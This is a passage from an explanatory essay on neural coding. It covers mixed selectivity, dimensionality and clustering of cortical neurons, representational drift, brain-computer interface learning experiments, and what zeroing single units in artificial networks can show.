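Neurons in association cortex often respond to several variables, whereas under the energy argument each should carry only one, at least when the variables can reach their extreme values together. Association cortex includes the prefrontal and posterior parietal regions, which combine signals from several senses and relate them to memory, goals and movement. A neuron there may fire more for one picture than for another, but only while the animal is preparing a particular kind of response. Supporters of the population doctrine rely heavily on this mixed selectivity. They argue that it makes a population of neurons more useful to the cells that receive its signals, for reasons that no list of what each neuron responds to would reveal.

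### Linear and nonlinear mixing

Suppose an animal sees a square or a circle, in black or red. The table gives the firing rates of four imaginary neurons in spikes per second.

| Neuron | Black square | Red square | Black circle | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (colour only) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B (shape only) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C (linear mixture) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| D (nonlinear mixture) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

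Neuron C has *linear* mixed selectivity because its firing rate is the sum of separate contributions from colour and shape, so red adds 10 spikes whatever the shape. Neuron D has *nonlinear* mixed selectivity because red adds 10 spikes to its response to a circle but none to its response to a square.

Now suppose the animal must press a lever for a red square or a black circle, and do nothing for the other two pictures. A *linear readout* multiplies each neuron's rate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, roughly as a single downstream neuron might. No linear readout of A, B and C can solve this task. For each of these neurons, the rates for the black square and the red circle add up to the same number as the rates for the other two pictures (10 for A and B, 20 for C), so the same is true of any weighted sum of the three. But to solve the task, both totals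 for one pair of pictures must be above the threshold and both totals for the other pair below it, so the two sums would have to differ. A linear readout that includes neuron D can solve the task, because A + B − 2D gives 0, 10, 10 and 0, and a threshold of 5 separates the two pairs.

The activation vectors of A, B and C for the four pictures are four points in a plane. Adding neuron D moves one point out of the plane, so the four points span three dimensions. There are 16 ways to sort four pictures into "press" and "don't press". A linear readout can produce 14 of them without D and all 16 with it.

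If every neuron has pure or linear mixed selectivity, the share of classifications that a linear readout can perform shrinks quickly as variables are added. Three two-valued variables have 8 combinations, which can be sorted into two groups in 256 ways, and the readout can perform only 104 of these. With four variables, it can perform 1,882 out of 65,536. A linear readout can perform every classification if the activation vectors span as many dimensions as they can, which is one fewer than the number of combinations. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of possible classifications grows exponentially with dimensionality. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) use this to explain why the brain would have mixed neurons. They argue that highly specialised neurons produce low-dimensional representations, from which a linear readout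 cannot generate many responses that depend on several variables.

This counts against neurons that specialise in one variable, but not against specialists in general. Four neurons that each fire for exactly one of the four pictures also allow all 16 classifications, but only because each responds to a different combination. Neurons that respond to diverse nonlinear mixtures of the variables can separate whichever combinations a new task needs, so the combinations that matter don't have to be fixed in advance.

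### What happens on error trials

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues tested these ideas on recordings from about 200 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both and their order through a delay. In one version of the task, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other, it saw a larger set of objects and had to look at the original two in the right order. With four possible objects, there were 12 sequences without repeats, and therefore 24 conditions across the two versions of the task.

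There are about 16.8 million ways to divide 24 conditions into two classes. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these a linear readout of monkeys' prefrontal neurons could perform accurately, and derived the dimensionality of the neural activity from the logarithm of that number. The dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and collapsed when they made errors. On error trials, the identity of the objects could still be decoded, but the nonlinear mixing had weakened.

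Rigotti and colleagues also altered the data so that no neuron's average response distinguished the two values of some variable, such as the version of the task. They could still decode the variable from the population. For example, a neuron that fires only for red squares and black circles has the same average response to red and black, but anyone who knows the shape can tell the colour from its firing. If every neuron has equal averages for red and black, so does every weighted sum of them. A single linear readout therefore can't use this information, so the decoder has to take the other variables into account.

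*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar drop on error trials in mice. The mice had to combine an earlier cue with a later one to know which way to turn, a task with the same logical form as the lever task above. In retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, each cell carried 86 per cent less information about the correct combination on error trials than on correct ones. The difference was smaller in primary visual cortex. The mice completed both kinds of trial with similar timing, so they had probably not just stopped paying attention. Neither experiment manipulated the mixing, so some other disturbance might have caused both the loss of dimensionality and the error.

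The error trials matter because mixed selectivity is easy to produce. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated networks of 1,000 units with a reservoir, a pool of units whose connections to each other are random and fixed. Across 30 simulations, 99.9 per cent of the units showed mixed selectivity. A brain could therefore have many mixed neurons without having learned or evolved any special arrangement of them. Random connections alone don't as easily explain why the mixing weakens when the animal makes an error.

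### Costs of high dimensionality

High-dimensional representations make it harder to generalise. If every combination of variables has its own direction, a readout trained to respond to red squares generalises little to red circles. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal neurons first represented the numbers together with details such as their order. The decision then appeared in a low-dimensional form that did not depend on the particular numbers, and a decoder trained on some pairs generalised to others. Barrett and Miller (2026) view cortex more broadly as compressing signals into fewer dimensions, which loses detail that the brain must later infer.

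Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "dimensionality". According to an essay in The Transmitter, the word has no single definition, so activity can be both high- and low-dimensional. For example, the ring of activation vectors for line orientation in visual cortex has one *intrinsic* dimension, since a single angle specifies a point on it, but it can bend through many *embedding* dimensions of the space that contains it. Rigotti and colleagues measured the embedding dimensions, which a linear readout depends on.

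Even with that definition, the evidence conflicts on where in cortex dimensionality is highest. In monkeys that categorised colours and directions of motion, dimensionality fell from visual areas towards prefrontal cortex. A large study of mice, discussed below, found that it rose from sensory to cognitive areas. The tasks differed, and a task that requires an animal to discard detail may well lower the measured dimensionality.

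### How to test for types of neuron

A population of mixed neurons could still contain distinct types. One group might respond to colour and movement together and another to reward and shape, with no neurons in between. Neuroscientists call such a representation *categorical*. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats whether neurons form categories separately from whether they are mixed.

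The usual test begins by turning each neuron into a point whose coordinates are its response weights. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, did this as follows:

1. They fitted a model that predicted each neuron's firing from eight variables, including the side and contrast of a stimulus, the animal's choice and the movement of its whiskers. The fitted weights placed the neuron at a point in an eight-dimensional space.
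2. They divided the points into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
3. They calculated a silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the next one. They chose the k that gave the highest score.
4. They drew the same number of artificial neurons from a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and repeated steps 2 and 3 on these.
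5. After many such draws, they measured how far the real score lay above the artificial ones.

Step 4 is essential because k-means divides any data into clusters, even when there are no separate groups. If neurons vary more in their response to whisking than to other variables, their points form a long cloud, and k-means will split it into pieces that look like real clusters on a plot. Posani and colleagues show that some apparent clusters in a visual area were still visible in the artificial data.

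The comparison is also closely related to rotation. Suppose that, of 100 neurons, 50 have a weight of 1 for colour and 0 for shape, and the other 50 have the reverse. On a plot of colour weight against shape weight, they form two tight clusters, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). After a random rotation of the 100 native axes, each new axis is a random blend of all the neurons, so its colour weight is a sum of 50 small random numbers. The colour weights therefore follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the shape weights independently do the same. The rotation turns the two clusters into one round cloud but leaves every distance between activation vectors unchanged.

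The same happens in general. A random rotation of many neurons turns their weights into something close to a single Gaussian cloud, with the same average squares and products of weights as before. If the original neurons responded more strongly to one variable than to another, the cloud is elongated. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, describe unstructured mixed selectivity as a single isotropic cloud, one that is equally wide in every direction. A population like that looks the way it would if somebody had rotated its axes at random, whereas a population with clusters does not. (The comparison by Posani and colleagues differs slightly from a rotation because it keeps the mean of the cloud, which a random rotation would move close to zero.)

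Clusters are therefore evidence that the neuron axes are special, but a lack of clusters is weaker evidence that the axes aren't special. Suppose most neurons have small weights and a few have very large ones, spread evenly over all directions. The weights would form no clusters, but a random rotation would still make the very large ones disappear. A test of kurtosis (how heavy a distribution's tails are) could detect this case.

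### Random mixtures or types?

In 2014, David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland tested whether neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats come in types. They recorded from the neurons while the rats judged whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow. Each neuron had a weight for the rat's choice and a weight for whether the stimulus was heard or seen, which together form a vector. If the neurons came in types, each neuron's vector should point in nearly the same direction as the vectors most similar to it. The angles between these vectors were about as large as chance would produce, so the researchers concluded that the neurons did not fall into categories.

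*Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion about orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in evaluating options. In the task, described in the press release *適切な意思決定を可能にする神経回路* (2019), a rat smelled a mixture of two odours and chose the left or right port according to which was stronger. A correct choice earned water. One side gave a larger reward, and that side switched every 80 trials. The rat did best by following the odour when it was sure and choosing the side with the larger reward when it wasn't. Hirokawa and colleagues used a version of the angle test that allows for an elongated cloud, and found more structure than chance would produce. They clustered the neurons into nine groups, which corresponded to variables the rat needed for its decision.

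Hirokawa and colleagues also used light to identify the orbitofrontal neurons that send axons to the striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions. They found that these neurons carried a sustained representation of a single variable, the integrated value of the choice. This result is less likely to be a product of the clustering algorithm, because the researchers selected these neurons by where their axons go. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* also reports categorical coding in primates during economic choices, with different neurons encoding the value of individual offers, the option chosen and the value of that option.

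Parietal and orbitofrontal cortex may be organised differently. In *Cognition and the single neuron*, Christensen, Ott and Kepecs (2022) describe two approaches to frontal activity that have both been successful but seem incompatible. Choosing between them has been difficult because the experiments differ in species, region, task and method all at once.

Posani and colleagues tried to hold more of this constant by using public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, whose members train mice on the same task. A mouse sees a stimulus on one side of a screen and turns a wheel to bring it to the centre for a water reward. In long blocks of trials, the stimulus appears on one side 80 per cent of the time, so the mouse can also use its expectations. The dataset covered 43 cortical regions and nearly 14,000 neurons. After excluding neurons that the model fitted poorly, and then regions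 with fewer than 50 neurons left, they found significant clustering in only three places: primary visual cortex, primary auditory cortex and part of primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body surface. Clustering weakened from sensory towards cognitive regions, with a rank correlation of −0.63.

Even the three exceptions do not fit the traditional picture of sensory specialists. The clusters in primary visual cortex were not well separated, and they depended on whisking and trial block as well as on contrast and choice. When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from several somatomotor regions that were not clustered individually, the combined population was clearly clustered, because the regions differ from one another. The pooled prefrontal regions showed no such clustering. Since pooling increased the number of neurons, this result helps answer the objection that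 single regions had too few for a reliable test.

The paper has since appeared in *Nature* as "Rarely categorical and highly separable", according to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. Fusi says there that specialised neurons exist but are exceptions. This seems right for the mouse task. But the results don't refute Hirokawa and colleagues, because the wheel task did not make the mouse weigh odour against changing reward sizes, and neurons that specialise in integrated value might show it only when value varies. The eight variables also explained only 16 per cent of the variation in an average neuron's firing, so types that depend on something else the mouse was doing could have gone unnoticed.

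Researchers can also miss neurons with broader responses. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, a co-author of the mouse study, notes that reports of specialists typically come from single electrodes, which can overlook these neurons when they are quieter. Churchland, who helped to collect the mouse data, suggests that a less structured brain is easier to organise because axons don't need precise targets. A code that relies on specialists could therefore be harder to build even if, as argued earlier, it uses less axon.

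### How clustering limits dimensionality

Clustering and dimensionality are different properties, but one constrains the other. If a population consists of k groups of identical neurons, it behaves like k large neurons, and its activation vectors can't span more than k dimensions. Posani and colleagues worked out what happens when the neurons in each group vary. They measured dimensionality by the participation ratio,

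PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the principal axes of the activation vectors. Two equal variances give a ratio of 2, and variances of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.2. For M independent conditions and k randomly placed clusters, the maximum is

PR_max = M k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²),

where σ is the spread within a cluster relative to the spread of the cluster centres. With 16 conditions and four perfectly tight clusters, this comes to about 3. If neurons vary as much within a cluster as the centres do, it rises to nearly 8. The formula predicted the differences between mouse regions fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and measured values.

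A low participation ratio is not evidence that neurons are specialised. In the example with 100 neurons, rotation removed the clusters without adding a dimension.

Posani and colleagues also measured *shattering dimensionality*, the share of two-way divisions of the conditions that a linear readout can perform. It was above 0.9 in almost every region. They counted a division as readable at 65 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Before scoring, they merged any conditions that the readout could not tell apart, which left between 5 and 16 depending on the region. A region that distinguishes five conditions can therefore score as high as one that distinguishes 16. A high score shows that a linear readout can divide the conditions a region distinguishes in most of the possible ways.

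### Tuning that drifts over weeks

A neuron's tuning, described so far as fixed, can change over weeks. In 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues published recordings of the same neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of mice over about a month. The mice had already learned to run through a virtual maze and turn left or right according to a cue, and they continued to perform well. Most neurons responded consistently during the task within a day, but over weeks many gained, lost or changed their responses. Neuroscientists call this gradual change *representational drift*. The statistical properties of the population still remained similar from day to day.

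Carl Schoonover and colleagues reported a more extreme case in 2021, in the piriform cortex of mice, which processes smell. On any given day, they could tell from the neurons' activity which odour a mouse was smelling. But a linear readout trained on the first day performed close to chance after 32 days. Presenting an odour every day slowed the drift, which sped up again when the daily exposure stopped.

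Behaviour could remain stable while individual neurons drift if the geometry of the population's activity stays the same. Daniel Deitch and colleagues (2021) found some support for this in mice that repeatedly watched the same films. Individual neurons in several visual areas changed their responses over minutes to days, but the relationships between the activity patterns for different parts of a film remained stable. Drift would then resemble a rotation of the activation vectors, like the rotations that may separate two training runs of a language model.

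But preserving the geometry does not by itself keep behaviour stable. In the example from the beginning, two neurons fire at 30 and 40 spikes per second for picture A and at 40 and 30 for picture B. A readout that subtracts the second rate from the first gets −10 for A and 10 for B. If the neurons exchange roles over a month, the distance between the two activation vectors stays the same, but the old readout gives the wrong answer every time. For behaviour to stay stable, either the downstream cells must adjust or the drift must avoid the directions they read.

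Michael Rule and colleagues (2020) examined these possibilities in recordings from mouse parietal cortex. The drift degraded a fixed readout over time, but much less than unconstrained drift would have. They calculated that modest continuing changes in synapses could compensate. How far the geometry itself persists is less clear. Tyler Marks and Michael Goard (2021) found that neurons' responses to a natural film drifted in mouse visual cortex, while the same neurons' responses to simple moving gratings stayed largely stable. A rotation of the whole space would have changed both sets of responses, unless it left the directions used for the gratings unchanged. Some apparent drift may also come from changes in the animal's posture, movement or alertness between sessions.

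Tuning can also shift much faster. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that face-selective cells in macaques first used a code suited to detecting faces, then switched together to one suited to telling individual faces apart. A label such as "face neuron" may therefore become misleading partway through a cell's response.

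Drift makes it risky to label a neuron permanently, but it does not show that the neuron axes are arbitrary. Suppose every neuron carried exactly one variable and the neurons exchanged variables every few weeks. The labels would become outdated, but on any day the native axes would still separate the variables, while a rotated set would not. To show that drift erases this distinction, researchers would have to find that the whole distribution of tuning becomes more like that of a random rotation. Driscoll's recordings give no sign of this, since their statistics are similar from day to day.

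### Which findings depend on the neuron axes

Rotating the axes of neurons A and B in the table by 45 degrees turns two pure neurons into two mixed coordinates. In a system with no privileged basis, almost any choice of axes produces mixed coordinates, so it would be unsurprising to find that the system's individual units are mixed.

Finding neurons in cortex that respond to several variables is informative about how cortex uses its cells, because each neuron could have responded to only one. The energy argument gives a reason to expect single-variable neurons, and recordings show that some exist. In the monkeys that compared numbers, some prefrontal neurons responded only to number, only to order or only to the decision, while many others in the same region responded to combinations.

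Linear mixing depends on the choice of axes more than nonlinear mixing does. A rotation can turn pure neurons into linear mixtures, and can sometimes turn linear mixtures into pure coordinates. But if every neuron's response is a sum of separate contributions from colour and shape, so is every rotated coordinate, so no rotation of A, B and C will produce a coordinate that responds like D. Rotation can change how many coordinates are nonlinear, and by how much, but not whether the population contains any nonlinear mixing.

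The dimensionality argument needs no assumption about the neuron axes. The participation ratio uses the variances along the principal axes, and rotating the neuron axes does not change those variances. A linear readout can absorb any rotation into its weights. An analyst who had only rotated copies of the recordings would therefore find the same collapse on error trials. This no longer holds if the analyst first rescales each neuron to have the same variance, as many researchers do, because the result of rescaling depends on the starting axes.

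The argument assumes a readout that can give any weight to any neuron. A real cell receives input from only some of its neighbours, and each of those either excites or inhibits it. If a cell can sample only 50 of 10,000 neurons, it matters a great deal whether the information it needs is concentrated in those 50 or spread over all 10,000. High dimensionality guarantees that a suitable weighted sum exists, but whether a real cell can compute it depends on how the information is arranged relative to the neuron axes.

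## Brain-computer interfaces in motor cortex

A brain-computer interface lets an experimenter set the weights that a downstream cell would normally apply to neurons' activity. Electrodes record spikes in a monkey's motor cortex, the region that controls movement, and a computer program multiplies each neuron's spike count by a weight and uses the sums to move a cursor on a screen. The experimenter can make the cursor follow one neuron, an equal mixture of fifty, or any other direction in the space of activation vectors, and then test which of these directions the animal can control.

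### Food for the firing of one neuron

In *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity*, Eberhard Fetz (1969) gave monkeys a food pellet when a chosen neuron in precentral cortex, which includes motor cortex, fired at a high rate. The monkeys usually heard or saw a signal that tracked the neuron's firing. After several training sessions, they could raise the firing rate of a newly isolated cell by 50 to 500 per cent. In geometric terms, Fetz put a weight of 1 on one native axis and 0 on all the others.

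Monkeys can therefore control a neuron's firing, but they may not control that neuron alone. Suppose that the firing rates of neurons 1 and 2 always rise and fall together, and that those of neurons 3 and 4 do the same. A monkey could earn food for raising neuron 1's firing by raising 1 and 2 together. It could even raise neuron 1 while lowering neuron 3, because the two pairs vary separately. But it would need a new pattern of activity to raise neuron 1 while holding neuron 2 constant.

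Later experiments found that animals could control individual neurons with some selectivity. *Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning* describes early work in which monkeys raised the firing rate of one neuron while lowering that of another recorded through the same electrode. In *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980), researchers rewarded control of one neuron and monitored another in the opposite hemisphere. Both neurons changed their firing when the task began, but the second showed no significant change as the monkey gained control of the first. In *Operant conditioning of single units in rat motor cortex allows graded control* (2013), Ego-Stengel, Arduin and colleagues let rats move a water bottle with one neuron at a time, and the chosen neuron came to react faster than the other recorded neurons.

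Monkeys can also separate a neuron's firing from movement. In *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity* (1971), Fetz and Finocchio found consistent correlations between a cell's firing and the activity of particular arm muscles, but could break them by choosing what to reward. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, monkeys could control most motor-cortex cells within minutes, and could control some of those cells without moving.

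These results are compatible with a brain that can only recombine its existing activity patterns. Two neurons on one electrode may normally fire with different cells, and neurons in opposite hemispheres may be only weakly connected. To show independent control, an experimenter would have to reward a neuron for firing separately from the cells it normally fires with.

### The usual patterns of a population

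Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested this on whole populations. They recorded from the arm region of motor cortex in two macaques, with a 96-electrode array in each. They counted how often the voltage on each electrode crossed a threshold, without working out which neuron had fired. Each count, or channel, may combine spikes from several neighbouring neurons, so the 85 to 91 channels they used each day correspond only roughly to neuron axes.

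Each day began with 80 trials in which the monkey watched a cursor move to one of eight targets or moved it with a provisional program. Sadtler and colleagues divided the recordings into bins of 45 milliseconds, put all the channels on a common scale and applied *factor analysis*. This method describes the counts u in each bin as

u = Λz + ε,

where z is a list of ten numbers, called factors, that affect many channels at once. Each column of Λ gives the pattern of activity that goes with one factor, and ε is noise that is independent from channel to channel. The columns of Λ span a ten-dimensional subspace of the roughly 90-dimensional space of counts. Sadtler and colleagues call this subspace the *intrinsic manifold*. The best number of dimensions ranged from 4 to 16 and averaged about ten. On 89 per cent of days, a ten-dimensional model fitted nearly as well as the best one.

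We can describe the subspace in any basis, but factor analysis relies on the native basis to find it. The method assumes that noise is independent across coordinates, which is sensible for separate electrodes but not for arbitrary mixtures of them. Suppose two channels have independent noise with variances of 0.2 and 0.8. If we rotate to the sum and the difference of the channels, the noise in each new coordinate has a variance of 0.5, and the two noises have a covariance of −0.3. Factor analysis would attribute some of this covariance to a shared factor, so it could find a different subspace in the rotated data.

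### Two ways to change the mapping

The program used a weight matrix B to convert the counts u into factors, and a second matrix K to convert the factors into horizontal and vertical velocity, so each new set of counts contributed KBu to the cursor's velocity. The program also carried over most of the previous velocity, which made the movement smooth. With this mapping, the monkeys reached nearly every target, usually within a second, while their hands hardly moved.

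Sadtler and colleagues then changed the mapping in one of two ways:

- In a *within-manifold* change, they put the ten factors in a different order before converting them into velocity. The contribution became KPBu, where P is a permutation of the factors.
- In an *outside-manifold* change, they exchanged the counts of different channels before calculating the factors. The contribution became KBP′u, where P′ is a permutation of the channels.

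For example, suppose the four neurons from before set the cursor's speed to (u₁ + u₂) − (u₃ + u₄). Swapping the two pairs reverses the cursor's direction, and the monkey can recover by doing the opposite of what it did before. Swapping only neurons 2 and 3 gives (u₁ + u₃) − (u₂ + u₄), which is zero when the neurons in each pair fire at the same rate. To move the cursor, the monkey has to make the two neurons in a pair fire at different rates.

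The changes used in the experiment were less severe. From millions of candidates, Sadtler and colleagues picked mappings that were hard enough to require learning but still left the monkey some control. One monkey practised each new mapping for up to 600 trials, the other for up to 400.

### Learning within a session

Performance fell at first under both kinds of change. Within a session, the monkeys regained proficient control after within-manifold changes but generally not after outside-manifold ones, a difference that was highly significant in both monkeys. When the original mapping returned after a within-manifold change, the monkeys briefly did worse, which suggests they had learned something they had to undo. They showed no after-effect following outside-manifold changes, although the difference in after-effects between the two kinds of change was statistically significant in only one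 monkey.

Sadtler and colleagues left out sessions in which a monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new mapping. For one monkey, this removed 9 of 48 outside-manifold sessions but only 2 of 30 within-manifold sessions. If the monkey gave up sooner on mappings it could not learn, leaving out these sessions understates the difference in learning between the two kinds of mapping.

They also matched the two kinds of change so that both caused a similar initial drop in performance and had a similar angle between the old and new planes of activity that controlled the cursor. For one monkey, they also equalised the number of possible permutations. Both kinds of change would have required individual channels to alter their preferred directions of movement by similar amounts, so based on single-channel retuning alone, the two should have been equally hard to learn.

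Sadtler and colleagues suggest that population patterns may reflect the basic units of voluntary control better than individual neurons do. Their experiment revealed a limit on learning that the tuning of single channels does not predict. But it compared directions inside a subspace with directions outside it, and did not test whether neuron axes differ from other axes. To test this, an experimenter could reward a monkey for raising the activity of either one neuron or a random mixture of neurons, chosen so that the two vary equally in normal activity and lie equally close to the subspace. If the monkey learned to control the single neuron faster, that would show that neuron axes matter to learning.

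Fetz's result is also compatible with the subspace. When a native axis of length 1 is projected onto a ten-dimensional subspace of a 90-dimensional space, the squared length of the projection is 10/90 on average, so its typical length is about a third. A monkey limited to its usual patterns can still raise activity on most channels, although other channels will change at the same time. It can generally also set any two channels independently, unless their weights on the ten factors are proportional.

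### Why some patterns take longer to learn

Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, offer an explanation based on the connections between neurons. They simulated networks of 1,000 spiking neurons that hold two variables in memory. Each network reads the variables out of its own activity and feeds them back to its neurons. If the columns of Z are the two patterns of activity that carry the variables, at right angles and of length 1, the weights between the neurons are roughly

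W = ZZᵀ.

A rotation Q within the plane of the two patterns replaces Z with ZQ. The new weights are ZQQᵀZᵀ, which equals the original ZZᵀ because QQᵀ is the identity. The weights therefore depend on the plane but not on the choice of axes within it. A rotation R of the whole neural space changes the weights to RZZᵀRᵀ, which usually differs from ZZᵀ. In Wärnberg and Kumar's simulations, the old and new weights were highly correlated after the two patterns were swapped, but almost uncorrelated after the first 500 neurons were exchanged with the last 500.

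This explains why leaving the subspace might take extensive rewiring, if connections within motor cortex create the subspace. It also leaves open what the monkeys learned in a within-manifold session, where the model needs almost no rewiring. A monkey could succeed by re-aiming, for instance by intending a leftward movement to move the cursor up.

*Learning by neural reassociation* (Golub, Sadtler and colleagues, 2018) is consistent with this idea. Within a session, the monkeys kept a fixed repertoire of activity patterns and learned to use them for different movements. A better strategy was available, so short-term learning appears to be limited to familiar patterns, which make up only part of the subspace. One can also express that limit in any basis.

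Sadtler and colleagues expected that monkeys might learn outside-manifold mappings with several days of practice. In 2019, Emily Oby and colleagues reported that new patterns of activity did emerge over several days, and that these enabled monkeys to control the cursor under mappings their previous patterns did not suit. Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills* describes the link between the new patterns and the new ability as causal. That is fair, because the experimenters had written the program that turned each pattern into movement. It is harder to establish what produced the new patterns, because the electrodes recorded spikes and not synaptic strengths.

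The subspace therefore hinders fast learning but doesn't permanently limit what can be learned. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) reports a change in people too, but its recordings were made from the scalp, where each electrode picks up the combined activity of very many cells, so they can't show how any neuron's tuning changed.

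A simulation published in August 2026, *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, also produced larger errors after outside-manifold changes. But its within-manifold changes did not disrupt performance at all, whereas the monkeys initially did much worse after both kinds of change. The simulation therefore does not reproduce the difficulty that the monkeys overcame during a session.

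### Does the subspace follow from simpler facts?

In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham argued that apparent discoveries about populations of neurons may be by-products of known features, such as the tuning of single neurons and the correlations between them. They proposed comparing real recordings with artificial ones that have the same correlations across neurons, times and conditions but are otherwise random.

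The objection has obvious force in motor cortex. A common description of a neuron there is that its firing rate varies as a cosine of the direction of movement θ:

rate = b + m cos(θ − θₖ) = b + (m cos θₖ) cos θ + (m sin θₖ) sin θ,

where θₖ is the neuron's preferred direction. Every neuron's rate is then a baseline plus a weighted sum of the same two quantities, cos θ and sin θ. The average activation vectors for all directions lie in one plane, whether the recording includes 10 neurons or 10,000. Even without cosine tuning, the averages for eight targets can span at most seven dimensions. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* likewise names simple experimental tasks as one possible reason for low-dimensional activity, and structured connections as another.

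Sadtler and colleagues analysed short time bins from individual trials, so the limit of seven does not apply to their data. But factor analysis finds its subspace from the correlations between channels, and artificial recordings with the same correlations would yield the same subspace. The subspace therefore adds no information beyond those correlations.

The learning result is harder to dismiss because it comes from an intervention. If the activity were low-dimensional only because the task had eight targets, a monkey should have been able to produce other patterns when rewarded for them. Within a session, it mostly couldn't. The finding can also be described without a manifold, by saying that monkeys find it hard to independently control neurons that usually fire together. This description uses pairs of neurons instead of a subspace, but describing each neuron separately would not be enough.

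### Reaching cells with current and light

A brain-computer interface reads activity along a direction in neural space, and its program can use any set of weights equally easily. Driving activity along a chosen direction from outside is much harder. An electrode's current affects whichever cells and axons are close enough, so anatomy determines the mixture. Experimenters can use light to activate or silence selected neurons that carry light-sensitive proteins, but the light still acts on cells.

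To move the activation vector 10 spikes per second along the direction in which neuron 1 rises and neuron 2 falls equally, an experimenter has to raise neuron 1 by 7.1 spikes per second and lower neuron 2 by 7.1. This is impossible if neuron 2 is firing at only 5. Even when the rates allow it, the experimenter has to excite one cell and inhibit the other by the right amounts, and connections between them may change those amounts. For a direction that involves 10,000 neurons, the experimenter has to control all 10,000 this precisely. The native basis therefore determines which interventions are practical, even when the scientific claim concerns a subspace.

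Intervening on one cell usually affects others. Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht (2008) showed that rats could sometimes report the stimulation of a single neuron in somatosensory cortex, although the effect was small. Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2019) used light to activate selected neurons in the visual cortex of mice, and found that activating as few as two could reactivate a larger group and affect the mouse's behavior. The effect of stimulating a cell may therefore depend on the population it activates.

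### Zeroing one coordinate

In an artificial network, a researcher can remove any direction from an activation vector a by calculating

a′ = a − (a · v)v,

where v is a vector of length 1 along that direction. If v is a native axis, this sets one coordinate to zero. If v is a mixture of a thousand coordinates, the calculation is the same and hardly takes longer.

The earlier two-picture example shows what we can learn from such interventions. Picture A gives the vector (30, 40), and a readout subtracts the second number from the first.

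| Component removed | New vector | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | (30, 40) | −10 |
| First coordinate | (0, 40) | −40 |
| Second coordinate | (30, 0) | 30 |
| Sum direction | (−5, 5) | −10 |
| Difference direction | (35, 35) | 0 |

The readout uses the difference between the two coordinates, so zeroing either one changes it drastically. The whole signal disappears when the difference direction is removed, but removing the sum direction has no effect. Testing only the two coordinates would correctly show that both matter, but would miss the one direction that accounts for the output.

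This holds for any linear readout with weights w. The output is w · a, and removing the direction v subtracts (a · v)(w · v) from it. These contributions sum to w · a over the axes of any orthonormal basis, so if the output is not zero, every such basis has at least one axis whose removal changes it. Finding that zeroing one coordinate changes the output is therefore not evidence that the native basis is privileged.

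Silencing a neuron or zeroing a unit in an artificial network can show that an output depends on what was removed. For the neuron, this is a fact about a distinct cell, which a surgeon could damage or a drug could affect. For the unit, the result may depend on the choice of basis. If the activation vector containing the unit enters only linear maps, the network can be rotated without changing the function it computes, and zeroing the same coordinate can then have a different effect.

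Zero also has a clearer meaning for a neuron. A silent neuron sends no spikes, but the zero point of a linear layer can be arbitrary. Adding 5 to a coordinate on every input doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's constant term corrects for it. Setting the new coordinate to zero is then the same as setting the old one to −5. After ReLU, zero has a definite meaning because it is the value of an inactive unit. But removing an arbitrary direction there can produce a vector that the layer could never generate, such as (−5, 5) in the table. The output may then change a lot because the vector is unusual, not because information along that direction was lost.

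Comparing native axes with rotated ones takes a few lines of code in an artificial network, but in cortex it would require precise control over thousands of cells at once. In a network, a researcher can remove single coordinates and then random directions, keeping the changes similar in size. If removing a few of the coordinates affects a particular behaviour much more than removing random directions does, the native basis is probably special for that behaviour.

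## Network layers with elementwise nonlinearities

In artificial networks, the activation vectors just after an elementwise nonlinearity have the most in common with the firing rates of cortical neurons. They occur in the hidden layers of image classifiers and inside the feed-forward blocks of language models. The nonlinearity makes the network's computation depend on the native axes. Researchers have argued since at least 2013 about the separate question of whether a single unit in such a layer also represents something a person could name.

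### What a unit shares with a neuron

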